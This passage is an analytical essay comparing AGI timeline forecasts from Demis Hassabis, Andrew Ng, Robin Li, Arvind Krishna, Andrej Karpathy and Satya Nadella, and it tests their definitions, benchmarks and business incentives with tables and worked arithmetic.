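His main explanation is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software and other tools. He told Axios in May (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that agents were "really happening now" and that he could imagine how useful they would be after another year. Agents had made him more confident that the industry was on the right technical path. It was reasonable for them to change his view, because a year earlier he had named planning and agent-like behavior in the real world as unsolved problems.

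澎湃新闻 suggests that progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company Hassabis also founded, was another reason for the October forecast. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and reports that its system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting the hardest cases of how proteins bind to other molecules. That progress seems a poor reason to expect AGI sooner, because the system is specialized and the company was still preparing its first human trial.

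He may also have been trying to get people's attention. He told Axios that he had chosen some "a little bit provocative" terms, such as the "foothills of the singularity", so that governments and economists would prepare with more urgency. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. He didn't say he had adjusted his dates for the same reason, and he gave 2030 to several interviewers in much the same words. Still, wanting the public to hurry gave him some reason to mention the early end of his range.

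### Why he was slower than Amodei

At Davos, both men had in mind the mechanism that people in the industry call closing the loop. AI writes code and does research, which helps build a better AI, which does more of the research. Amodei thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, and he found it hard to see how the rest could take more than a few years. He said his disagreement with Hassabis about dates "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding".

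Hassabis agreed that the loop could work in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer quickly. He was less sure about the natural sciences. A chemist may have to make and test a new compound to learn whether it behaves as predicted, and faster software doesn't remove that wait. Robots add another delay because somebody has to build the hardware. He thought that closing the loop in some fields might require AGI first, in which case the loop couldn't produce it.

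Hassabis was also forecasting something harder than Amodei was. At Davos he added physical abilities to his definition of AGI, citing elite athletes' control over their bodies. Amodei has no such requirement. In June Hassabis told an audience in Cannes that a model improving itself on text and code alone would not reach AGI, because intelligence has to understand the physical world, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). A model that did all of Anthropic's research could therefore meet Amodei's criteria years before any system met those of Hassabis.

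The definition can't explain why his date moved, though, unless he relaxed it. Reports of his October interview still give the full range of human cognitive abilities as the standard, but they don't mention athletes or robots. He may have dropped the physical requirement or just not brought it up.

### One or two missing breakthroughs

In January, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether the limits of current models were inherent to LLMs. Hassabis said that scaling up existing methods might be enough, but that if pushed, he would guess AGI needed "one or two more" big breakthroughs, and he named several candidates.

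Of these, Hassabis discussed continual learning at the greatest length. The numbers inside a model normally stay fixed once a company releases it. A user can tell the model something new, but this only enters the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. The model therefore starts each conversation with the same abilities, whereas a person in a new job keeps improving for months. Hassabis wants experience to change the model itself, and he said that nobody had solved this. DeepMind's AlphaZero programs did keep learning by playing board games against themselves, but a game has fixed rules and a clear winner.

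Memory is a closely related problem. According to *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), anonymous notes on two of his interviews, a context window of a million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video. He considers ever longer windows a patch. The brain replays experiences during sleep and keeps what matters, and he thinks AI needs something similar.

Long-term planning is also on his list. He told Kantrowitz that people will spend four years on a degree to get a better job in ten, while AI systems could plan only over short periods. He thinks long-term planning will require a world model, and he sees the beginnings of one in Veo, Google's video generator, because a system that makes realistic video must have learned something about how liquids and objects move. He admitted that the physics isn't completely accurate. Errors that a viewer wouldn't notice could still make a robot drop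 a glass.

The last problem is consistency, which is part of his definition. Business Chief cites ARC-AGI-3, a new benchmark that in March 2026 tested whether AI could learn and adapt in unfamiliar environments. The leading models scored below 1%, while the human participants got perfect scores. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, told an interviewer that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

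By May Hassabis put the chance that AGI still needed one or two breakthroughs at 50%, according to the same notes. That is hard to square with a forecast of 2030 "plus or minus a year". He attached no probability to that range, but suppose he was 90% sure of AGI by the end of 2031. Suppose also that existing methods are certain to get there by then if no breakthrough is needed. If *p* is the chance of AGI by the same date when a breakthrough is needed, then

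0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *p* = 0.9

and *p* is 0.8. He would have to be 80% sure that researchers will make discoveries nobody can yet describe, and build them into working systems, in about five and a half years. The assumption about existing methods is generous, so the real figure would have to be higher.

Perhaps he is that sure. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, and his own laboratory has produced several of the field's best-known results. He also has an interest in saying that AGI needs breakthroughs, since that would favor a company with a large research staff over one that mostly scales up. But the timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict, so his wider range from January suited this argument better than the narrow one that replaced it.

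### A test of invention

Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that an AGI should be able to come up with "a breakthrough conjecture", which he considers much harder than proving one. In physics it should produce something like general relativity, and in art a new genre instead of a pastiche of old ones. He thought the systems of January 2026 were nowhere near this, no matter how many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems they solved. AI proved far more famous conjectures later that year, but people had come up with those too.

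Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do all this would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have done each of these things. Einstein, for example, came up with general relativity with an ordinary human brain. That is a fair answer for any one achievement, but Hassabis wants a single system that could do this across all fields, which no person has ever done. A system could be better than nearly everyone at nearly everything and still fall short of his standard, so what he calls AGI is closer to what Altman calls superintelligence than their shared use of "AGI" suggests.

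He has turned the idea into an experiment, the "Einstein test", in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to a certain year and see whether it could make Einstein's discoveries by itself. Reports differ on the cutoff year and the target discoveries. Kanchwala gives 1911 and general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) gives 1901 and the papers Einstein published in 1905.

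By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the observation that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region, which became the starting point of general relativity. A system with the 1911 cutoff could build on that work, while one with the 1901 cutoff would have to find the starting point too.

Passing either version would be impressive if no later writing had slipped into the training text. A failure would be harder to interpret. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed as well, and far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern LLM trains on, so the system might fail because it had too little to learn from.

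### The argument with LeCun

In December 2025 Hassabis and LeCun argued publicly over whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder reports that LeCun had again said it doesn't and had called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the human brain is a highly general learning system. Musk said "Demis is right", according to a report on Webull, a brokerage site.

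A universal intelligence could learn any task, which no finite mind can do. People are bad at many things computers do easily, such as remembering a million random digits. A general intelligence only has to learn a very wide range of tasks, as the same person can learn chess, nursing and Portuguese. LeCun is right that human abilities are narrow compared with every possible problem, but Hassabis is right that they are broad compared with the problems people care about, which is the sense of "general" that matters for AGI. Both men expect machines to match people eventually, so their argument has almost no bearing on when that will happen.

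Hassabis and LeCun's disagreement about LLMs matters more for the forecasts, and press coverage sometimes hid it. In January 2026 Fortune presented both men as saying at Davos that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. But Hassabis told Kantrowitz that month that he was sure large foundation models, the broad class that includes LLMs, would be a key component of AGI. He was unsure only whether other components would be needed. He said he disagreed with LeCun's view that these models are a dead end.

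Hassabis and LeCun also want to build world models in different ways. Hassabis counts Veo's videos as progress, while LeCun designed JEPA to work without generating video. If LeCun's approach is right, one of the signs of progress Hassabis relies on is misleading, and 2029 is probably too early for AGI.

### Support for a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Hassabis, Altman and Musk backed him, according to *AI leaders beg*, a December article on the news site Axios. Hassabis had already said at Davos in January that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, even compared with his own timeline, so that society could get the transition right. Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own and wished they had five to ten years. Hassabis's support in September therefore does not necessarily mean that he had become alarmed by how close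 AGI was.

Hassabis's wish for a slower pace came before his short forecast, and it is weak evidence of how confident he was. Someone sure that AGI was 50 years away would have little reason to ask for a slowdown now, but even a one-in-ten chance of it arriving within five years could be reason enough for someone who thought the world was unprepared.

The cynical explanation, that slowdowns help companies that have fallen behind, may fit what Hassabis said in September, but it doesn't explain why he said much the same thing in January, when Google was widely thought to have caught up with OpenAI. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes model delays and a string of senior departures before the August reorganization, which could have made a slowdown more attractive to Google by September.

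Hassabis made his October forecast a month after backing the slowdown, and it gave a shorter timeline than his previous one. He presumably doesn't expect a slowdown, or at least not one long enough to matter. He has himself proposed only 30 days of independent testing before the most powerful models are released, which is about 4% of two years. If governments do impose a long pause and AGI arrives in 2032, he could reasonably say that the pause explains the miss, but then nobody could tell whether his forecast had been good.

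### Whether he was a skeptic

Until early 2026 there was a decent case for calling him one. At Davos, Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer, and Musk had said a month earlier that AGI would come in 2026. Hassabis was saying five to ten years. He also criticized the claims of his competitors, telling Kantrowitz that AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term for commercial gain" and asking why companies that thought it was around the corner would bother with advertising. (They might need the money to build it.)

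But Hassabis never doubted that AGI was coming or that its effects would be enormous. In June 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reported him saying that AGI would let people start colonizing the galaxy in 2030. He has also said that its effect will be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution's and will come ten times as fast. These claims are unusual for a skeptic, and even his cautious forecasts put AGI decades earlier than Ng's did.

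Hassabis is therefore more skeptical of current systems and other people's dates than of AGI itself. By October 2026 the "skeptic" label no longer fit his own dates either, because two to three years is well within the five-year limit for a short-timeline leader. Amodei was forecasting the same in January 2025, as Kanchwala notes. If Hassabis is now right and AGI arrives in 2029, the "five to ten years" he gave in January 2026 will have been too long.

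## Andrew Ng and others who said a decade or more

Hassabis brought his forecast forward in 2026, but Ng still puts AGI decades away, roughly where he put it before ChatGPT came out. He doesn't object to LLMs and teaches people to build products with them. He expects a long wait because he takes the definition of AGI literally, as AI that can do "any intellectual task that a human can", and because engineers still put so much work into training each model. Robin Li of Baidu and Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, also thought AGI would take a decade or more. Arvind Krishna of IBM gave no date, but he thinks today's technology has almost no chance of reaching AGI.

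### What Ng said

The earliest forecast in the table comes from *AGI Progress Report*, an undated letter by Ng to his newsletter's readers. He probably wrote it in 2022, because it treats chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason in steps) as a recent advance and doesn't mention ChatGPT. Business Insider's *AI companies that say AGI is close are using dubious definitions* (2024) reports the next forecast. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’* quotes what he told NBC News at a conference in November 2025, and PYMNTS reports the latest forecast.

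| When | What Ng said about AGI | Calendar range |
|---|---|---|
| Probably 2022 | "What might be a 50- or 100-year journey" | About 2070 to 2120 |
| September 2024 | Decades away, and perhaps not in our lifetime | 2044 or later |
| November 2025 | "No way" that today's training gets there "just by itself" | No date |
| February 2026 | "Closer than before, yet many decades away" | 2056 or later |

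The calendar range is based on taking "decades" to mean at least two and "many decades" at least three. On that reading, several years of rapid progress barely shortened Ng's forecast. In the letter he described the past year as "one year of wildly exciting progress" on the journey to AGI. He seems to assume that future years will bring about as much progress, but if AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei expects, a year could bring much more.

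Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that in September 2026 Ng accused the AI industry of stoking fears to win publicity and shape regulation. He gave no new date for AGI. In 2023 he had told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. His long timeline can't explain a number that low. Even if he gave AGI only a one-in-ten chance of arriving within that century, he would have to put the chance of it then killing everyone at about one in a million.

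### Why Ng expects a long wait

In the 2024 interview that Business Insider covered, Ng gave three examples of what an AGI could learn: driving a car, flying a plane and writing a PhD thesis. Machines can already do some of this. Li said in late 2025 that Baidu was running driverless taxis in about 22 cities. But Baidu's engineers built that system for driving, and it can't write a thesis. Ng's definition requires one system that can learn everything people can, including the hardest tasks, so quick progress on the others doesn't show that AGI is close.

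Ng also told NBC News that the "training recipes" are complex and that people still do much of the work by hand, which is another reason to expect slow progress. If each new skill takes a team of engineers several months, thousands of skills could easily take decades. This argument is easier to defend than LeCun's because it doesn't depend on LLMs being a dead end. But it assumes that people will keep doing the work, and it would be much weaker if AI took over designing its own training.

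Ng also thinks people have made this mistake before. His letter quotes IBM's 2011 promotion of Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and DeepMind's description of AlphaGo, which played the board game Go. Some people mistook each for a bigger step toward general intelligence than it was. LLMs have superhuman abilities too, he writes, "just as a calculator exhibits superhuman abilities in arithmetic". The comparison is a useful warning about single abilities, but it understates the range of LLMs. The same model can write code, translate and explain a contract, a far wider range than Watson or AlphaGo had.

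Ng's complaint about loose definitions has held up better. In 2024 he said that if companies lowered the bar for AGI, "of course we could get there in 1 to 2 years". Two years later, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. Ng deserves some credit for predicting this, but a bar lower than his could still be high. An AI that did most paid work better than people would matter enormously, even if it couldn't learn to fly a plane.

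Ng says he is keeping to the "original definition" of AGI, but that definition never came with an agreed test, which is partly why companies could stretch the term. Shane Legg, a DeepMind cofounder who helped popularize the term in the early 2000s, was still proposing ways to measure AGI in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Ng would rather talk about applications than AGI. Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) credits him with popularizing the term "agentic AI" in 2024, for systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. He argued that these might create more value in the near term than larger models. The same article cites a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, 56% of whom reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI over the previous year. That suggests much work remains on applications, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive,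 since businesses can be slow to profit from a technology that is improving quickly.

### The Turing-AGI Test

Ng proposed his test, several days of unfamiliar work on a computer, because he thinks the existing tests measure the wrong things. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge chats by text and tries to tell a computer from a person. Ng points out that when the Loebner Prize competition ran it, programs did better by imitating human typing errors. Modern benchmarks use questions fixed in advance, so developers end up tuning their models to those questions, at least indirectly. In Ng's test, the judge invents the task on the day, which avoids both problems.

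But Ng doesn't say how many jobs the AI must do or how many judges it must satisfy. If it were tested only on call center work, passing would show only that it can learn that job. If a judge could keep trying new jobs, the AI would eventually fail one. A fairer version might pick 50 computer-based jobs at random, give skilled people the same training as the AI, and require the AI to match them in at least 45.

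GPT-6 Astra would probably have failed that version in September 2026. AGI Society lists OpenAI's results for the model on two tests of computer work, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Ng distrusts fixed benchmarks like these, but a model that fails more than half the tasks on AutomationBench is unlikely to match skilled workers in 45 out of 50 jobs.

The test also creates a problem for Ng's forecast, because an AI could pass it and still fall short of his definition. He wrote that it would be "wonderful" if the test gave companies a clear target for claiming "the mantle of achieving AGI". If an AI passed in 2028, its maker could claim AGI by Ng's test, and Ng could say his forecast still stood. He would need to say in advance whether the test or the definition counts.

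### Robin Li and the business of applications

Li is the chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company where Ng was once chief scientist. At a Paris conference in May 2024, he said that AGI was "more than 10 years away" and that nobody knew how to reach it, NBC Bay Area reports. He also complained that AI was improving too slowly. At an event later that year, he gave a range of 10 to 30 years, or 2034 to 2054, according to Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst*. He was more positive about current products, and prematurely claimed at the same event that the problem of inaccurate chatbot answers had "pretty much been solved".

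By November 2025, Robin Li no longer seemed interested in predicting when AGI would arrive. "I'm not even convinced that there is so-called AGI," he told Campbell (2026) in *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*. But his definition had changed from AI as smart as a human, in 2024, to one model that is better than anyone at everything. A person could doubt that such a model will ever exist and still expect human-level AI in 2034, so he didn't really withdraw his earlier forecast.

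Asked about the next ten years, Li told Campbell that a year earlier he couldn't have imagined AI looking as powerful as it did. He had recently found progress too slow, so his surprise is a good reason to put less weight on his 2024 range. In May 2026 he was urging developers to build applications and judge success by "daily active agents", according to Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026).

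This emphasis suits Baidu, which Li says probably can't match what Google and OpenAI spend on training models. It also suits Ng, who founded the online course company Coursera and DeepLearning.AI. NBC News' *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans* (2025) describes him as a researcher turned educator turned investor. In one letter, Ng worries that talk of AGI discourages young people from learning to code, and says that better frontier models won't displace many valuable applications for a long time. Both beliefs are good for his businesses. But excitement about AGI also sells AI courses, and his view has changed so little since about 2022 that his interests probably don't explain much of it.

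### Arvind Krishna's one percent

In a 2025 interview with The Verge, *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, Krishna put the odds that the "current set of known technologies" would lead to AGI at 0 to 1 percent. He attached no date to that estimate. He thought AGI would need some way to combine LLMs with the hard knowledge people have built up over thousands of years, and even then he said only "maybe".

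Someone could agree with all of this and still expect AGI by 2030, if they thought the missing technology would arrive soon. Krishna is still more doubtful than Hassabis, who in May 2026 gave a 50% chance that AGI needed no further breakthroughs, at least 50 times the chance Krishna gave. Krishna's estimate would be hard to score, because almost any successful system will contain something new, and he could say that the new part made the difference.

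He was more precise about quantum computing, in which IBM is investing heavily. In the same interview, he gave a 20 to 30 percent chance of something remarkable within about three and a half years, and much better odds within four and five years. Similar odds by date for AGI would have been much more useful than his 1%.

Krishna brought up AGI while arguing that the industry was spending too much. At $80 billion per gigawatt of data centers, he said, the roughly 100 gigawatts that companies had announced would cost $8 trillion and require about $800 billion in profit just to pay the interest, which implies an interest rate of 10%. Morgan (2025), in *IBM’s CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, had heard $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price and 5% interest, the interest would be $250 billion a year, less than a third of Krishna's figure.

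Ng's argument is about profits. He worries that hype will create an investment bubble and that interest in AI will collapse when the bubble bursts, as it did in earlier "AI winters". Such a collapse could delay AGI, which might then take decades partly because investors had expected it within a few years.

### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still a decade away, or around 2035. He was responding to people who had called 2025 the "year of agents". Willison (2025) explains in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that by an agent Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern you would hire, a much higher standard than software that can use tools. Zvi agreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that calling 2025 the year of the agent was at least premature.

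A decade seemed long only in comparison with other forecasts. Karpathy called his ten-year timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, according to Fortune (2025), which means he was comparing himself with people who expected AGI in one to two years. Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, objected that Karpathy was using a definition of AGI from his time at OpenAI, so the gap between him and the optimists was smaller than it looked.

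Five months later, Karpathy's own work had changed completely. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reports that he was in a "state of psychosis" trying to figure out what was possible with AI agents. He didn't give a new AGI date, and the change doesn't contradict his old one, because coding is among the easiest kinds of work for AI to check. But at least for programming, agents had become useful much sooner than "the decade of agents" suggested. This also counts against Ng's argument about manual training, since writing code is a large part of that work.

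Wiblin (2026) begins *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* with Karpathy's forecast, then reviews the evidence that followed. He finds the signs of acceleration impressive but less decisive than they first look. He thinks one of the biggest open questions is why AI does so much better on clean, well-defined tasks than on messy ones.

### What could count against "decades" before the 2040s

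AGI that met Ng's own definition would immediately prove him wrong, but he named no interim milestones, so critics have little else to check. Surveys can show how unusual his view is. In one cited by PYMNTS, AI experts gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That target is harder than Ng's because it includes physical work and requires AI to beat people on cost, yet the experts expected it sooner than "many decades" implies.

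Reasonable milestones would come from his own examples and arguments:

| Milestone | What it would test |
|---|---|
| One AI matches skilled people in 45 of 50 randomly chosen computer jobs | Whether AI can learn most office work |
| The same AI learns to drive a truck and fly a plane in a simulator, with about as much teaching as a person gets | Whether one system can learn very different skills |
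| An AI chooses a research question and writes a PhD thesis that examiners accept | Whether AI can do long, original intellectual work |
| A company adds a major new skill to a model without engineers designing the training | Whether progress still depends on manual work |

Ng's forecast could still be right if AI passed any one of these tests, because his definition of AGI covers every intellectual task. But if AGI is at least 30 years away, AI should find most of them hard to pass soon. If it passed three of the four by 2030, Ng would need a new justification for "many decades", preferably one that named the tasks he still expected to take that long.

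Some evidence already points against Ng's long timeline. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments. Leading models had scored below 1% in March 2026. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9%. The benchmark's makers warn that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and the test environments are far simpler than a job. Still, learning unfamiliar things is central to Ng's definition of AGI, and someone who expected AGI in 2056 would probably not have predicted such a large jump in six months.

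The messier experiments that Wiblin describes are closer to what Ng has in mind. In one, AI managers run a real cafe and shop, and deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. As of July 2026, models still struggled with complex real-world tasks, which partly supports Ng. An AI that ran several such businesses profitably for a year, without people rescuing it, would be better evidence against "decades" than another high benchmark score.

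## Satya Nadella and Arthur Mensch: AGI is the wrong thing to measure

Ng wants companies to keep to a strict definition of AGI, but Nadella and Mensch would rather companies stopped treating AGI as a goal. Neither man has given a year for its arrival, so we can't compare their views with the other skeptics' dates. Nadella would instead measure economic growth, and Mensch would measure how long an AI agent can work reliably. The two measures gave opposite impressions in 2026, when growth in rich countries was still ordinary but agents were completing far longer tasks than they could in 2023.

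### Nadella's ten percent

In a February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella – Microsoft's AGI Plan & Quantum Breakthrough*, Nadella said, "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me." He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year, or developed countries growing at 5% after inflation. He made a similar argument about global growth in a talk that March, recorded in Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision*.

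Nadella reasons that since people keep comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, it ought to produce that kind of growth. Growth figures are harder for AI companies to present selectively than test scores, because the companies choose which scores to publish but don't compile the national accounts. Nadella also expected most of the gains to go to the businesses that use AI rather than to technology companies, and a measure of the whole economy would capture those gains.

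Nadella got some of the economics wrong, though. He said developed countries were growing at about 2%, or roughly zero after inflation, and The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* repeated the claim. But the usual 2% figure is already adjusted for inflation. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was also much slower than the 10% he compared it to. Economic historians generally put British growth in its early decades at 1 to 2% a year.

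Nadella also objected that "all cognitive labor", Patel's suggested definition of what AGI would automate, keeps changing. In his example, if an AI sorts his email, he has a new job reviewing the three drafts it picks out for him. When Patel asked whether AI would ever do that job too, Nadella replied that it might, but that by then "there will be a third thing".

This is a good reason not to define AGI by a list of today's tasks, but a weaker reason to think people will always have something left to do, because an AI that can learn anything a person can could also learn the third thing. Patel brought up horses, which are still better than cars on some terrain but no longer have millions of jobs. Nadella answered that people have valued this narrow kind of work for only about 200 years and could come to value other kinds. That may be true, but it's about what people will do after AGI and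 doesn't make AGI any less likely.

Patel also suspected that 10% growth would require something like AGI. In a world economy of about $100 trillion, that growth would add around $10 trillion of output each year, while all the world's wages total about $60 trillion. It is hard to see where that much output would come from unless AI did a large share of the work. Nadella didn't dispute the arithmetic and turned to how societies would share the income. If Patel is right, Nadella's benchmark is harder to meet than most definitions of AGI, and the world would probably meet it later.

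### The growth figures

No large rich economy is close to Nadella's benchmark. The table compares the benchmark with the International Monetary Fund's January forecast for 2026.

| Economy | Nadella's benchmark | IMF forecast for 2026 | Years to double at the forecast rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 10% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Advanced economies | 5% | 1.8% | 39 |
| United States | 5% | 2.4% | 29 |

At 10% a year, the world economy would double in a little over seven years. In June 2026, Nadella was still using a figure of 2%. At a live recording of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, he said that if companies boast about their models while the economy grows at 2%, "this is not going to end well" (StationLM, *'Hard Fork' Live, Part 1*, 2026).

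The benchmark needs to be more precise before anyone can use it. Nadella never said how long the growth had to last. Advanced economies grew by more than 5% in 2021 because businesses reopened after the pandemic lockdowns, and China grew at around 10% a year for roughly three decades without modern AI. A reasonable version would require several years of fast growth across the world, starting from a normal year.

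Nadella's forecast for the technology industry could come true and world growth could still fall far short of his 10% benchmark. In October 2025, TBPN Digest (2025) reported him saying that technology made up 4 to 5% of world output and would rise to 10 to 15% over the next decade. If its share rose from 5% to 15% while the rest of the economy grew at its usual 3% a year, total growth would average only about 4.2% a year. For total growth to reach 10% with the same rise in technology's share, everything outside technology would have to grow at almost 9% a year.

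### Why growth comes late

By November 2025, Nadella was talking about growth over a much longer period. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, his second interview with Patel, he said that growth from the Industrial Revolution appeared only after about 70 years of diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. He thought this might take 20 or 25 years with AI, "if we're lucky", which would mean 2042 to 2047 if counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022. On this view, growth in 2026 should be ordinary, so ordinary growth is very weak evidence about what AI can do.

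The delay comes partly from how companies work. Nadella's example was a multinational company preparing a forecast before it had personal computers. Employees sent faxes around, then somebody turned them into a memo and circulated that. Giving one of them a spreadsheet wouldn't have helped much until the company changed the whole process. Similarly, an AI that can write a report in a minute won't help much if three managers still take a week to approve it.

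Liability also slows the deployment of AI. Nadella told Patel in February 2025 that nobody could deploy an AI unless some person took legal responsibility for it, and he expected the courts to become a problem before any runaway AI did. His argument seems right for medicine or banking, but less so for software, where companies can often test the result and undo a mistake.

Growth can also lag because AI improves some kinds of work much more than others. If programming were 2% of the economy and AI made programmers ten times as productive overnight, companies that wanted no more software than before could save 90% of its cost, or 1.8% of output. That would be a huge change for programmers, but it would be a one-time addition of less than two percentage points to growth. Growth of 10% every year would need gains like that in one large industry after another.

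These are good explanations, but they also mean that low growth, by Nadella's benchmark, won't count as evidence against AI for a long time. If growth is still 2% in 2035, he can say that diffusion takes 20 years. Growth is therefore almost useless for judging what AI could do in 2026.

In the second interview, Patel mentioned "2040 timelines" while asking how much Microsoft should invest. Nadella neither accepted nor rejected the date, so it shouldn't be read as his AGI forecast. He answered that research computing should be budgeted like any other research and that the rest should follow demand.

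### What jobs could show

If AI were already replacing workers, the effect might appear in employment before it appeared in growth. The first sign would probably be slower hiring rather than layoffs, because a company that gets more work out of its current staff can save money by leaving vacancies unfilled.

Even then, it would be hard to tell whether AI was the cause. If a country's white-collar employment had been falling since spring 2023, when GPT-4 was about a month old, AI could hardly explain the start of the decline, though higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom might. AI could explain more of the later decline, but a single total for the whole period couldn't separate the causes.

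Job losses that everyone noticed might also barely change growth. Suppose that over three and a half years AI came to do 1% of a country's jobs, and everyone who would have held those jobs was working productively elsewhere. Output would be perhaps 1 or 2% higher than otherwise, which is roughly half a percentage point of extra growth a year at most. That would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. If those people had no work at all, there might be no extra growth.

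Nadella told Patel in February 2025 that democracies would not be stable if capital earned a return and labor did not. But an economy could meet his benchmark by growing at 10% while most of the income went to the owners of data centers.

### What Microsoft builds

In the first interview, Patel tested how seriously Nadella took his own benchmark. He asked whether Microsoft should be spending $800 billion on data centers instead of $80 billion if the world economy might soon grow by an extra $10 trillion a year. Nadella agreed with the logic but said that supply and demand had to match at some point. He expected the industry to overbuild and looked forward to renting the excess cheaply in 2027 and 2028.

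Microsoft had already acted on this caution. In the second half of 2024, it gave up data center sites it had planned to lease, and competitors took some of them. After the pause, Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and joined the second interview, lowered his forecast of Microsoft's capacity by 2028 from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5.

Someone who thought AGI was two years away would presumably have wanted all the capacity he could get. But Nadella also had ordinary business reasons to wait. He didn't want to fill his buildings with one generation of chips just before a better one came out, or to depend on a single large customer. Even so, Microsoft's capital spending had roughly tripled in two years, and Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive, said the company was trying to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. These plans fit someone who expects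 AI to be very important but doesn't want to risk the company on a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

### The AGI clause

For years, Microsoft also had a contractual reason to care about who could declare AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The companies changed the terms several times.

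| Agreement | How the contract settled whether AGI had arrived | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter gave the only public definition | Commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion in total | Commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it | Exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and access to confidential research methods |
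| April 2026 | AGI no longer affects the terms | Nothing |

The October 2025 agreement, which Microsoft (2025) outlined, made a declaration of AGI much less risky for the company. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI. Its access to research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel never verified AGI. It also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

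The clause disappeared six months later, for reasons that had little to do with how close AGI was. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Under the new deal, Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive but still runs through 2032. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. These payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to TagTeam's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

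When Nadella mocked companies for "self-claiming" AGI in February 2025, OpenAI, his largest AI partner, could have hurt Microsoft by successfully claiming it. A benchmark of 10% world growth suited him well because it was years away at best and no company could meet it by announcement. The reported $100 billion condition already gave Microsoft some protection, but Nadella still had good reason to discourage the idea that OpenAI could decide whether it had reached AGI.

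In June 2026, two months after the clause ended, Nadella still used 10% growth as his benchmark for AGI, according to the summary in *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026). He added that customers would have to get as much value from AI as it cost to run. If the contract had been his main reason for using the growth benchmark, he should have lost interest in it after April. That he kept using it suggests he believes in it, though people also tend to stick with positions they have taken in public.

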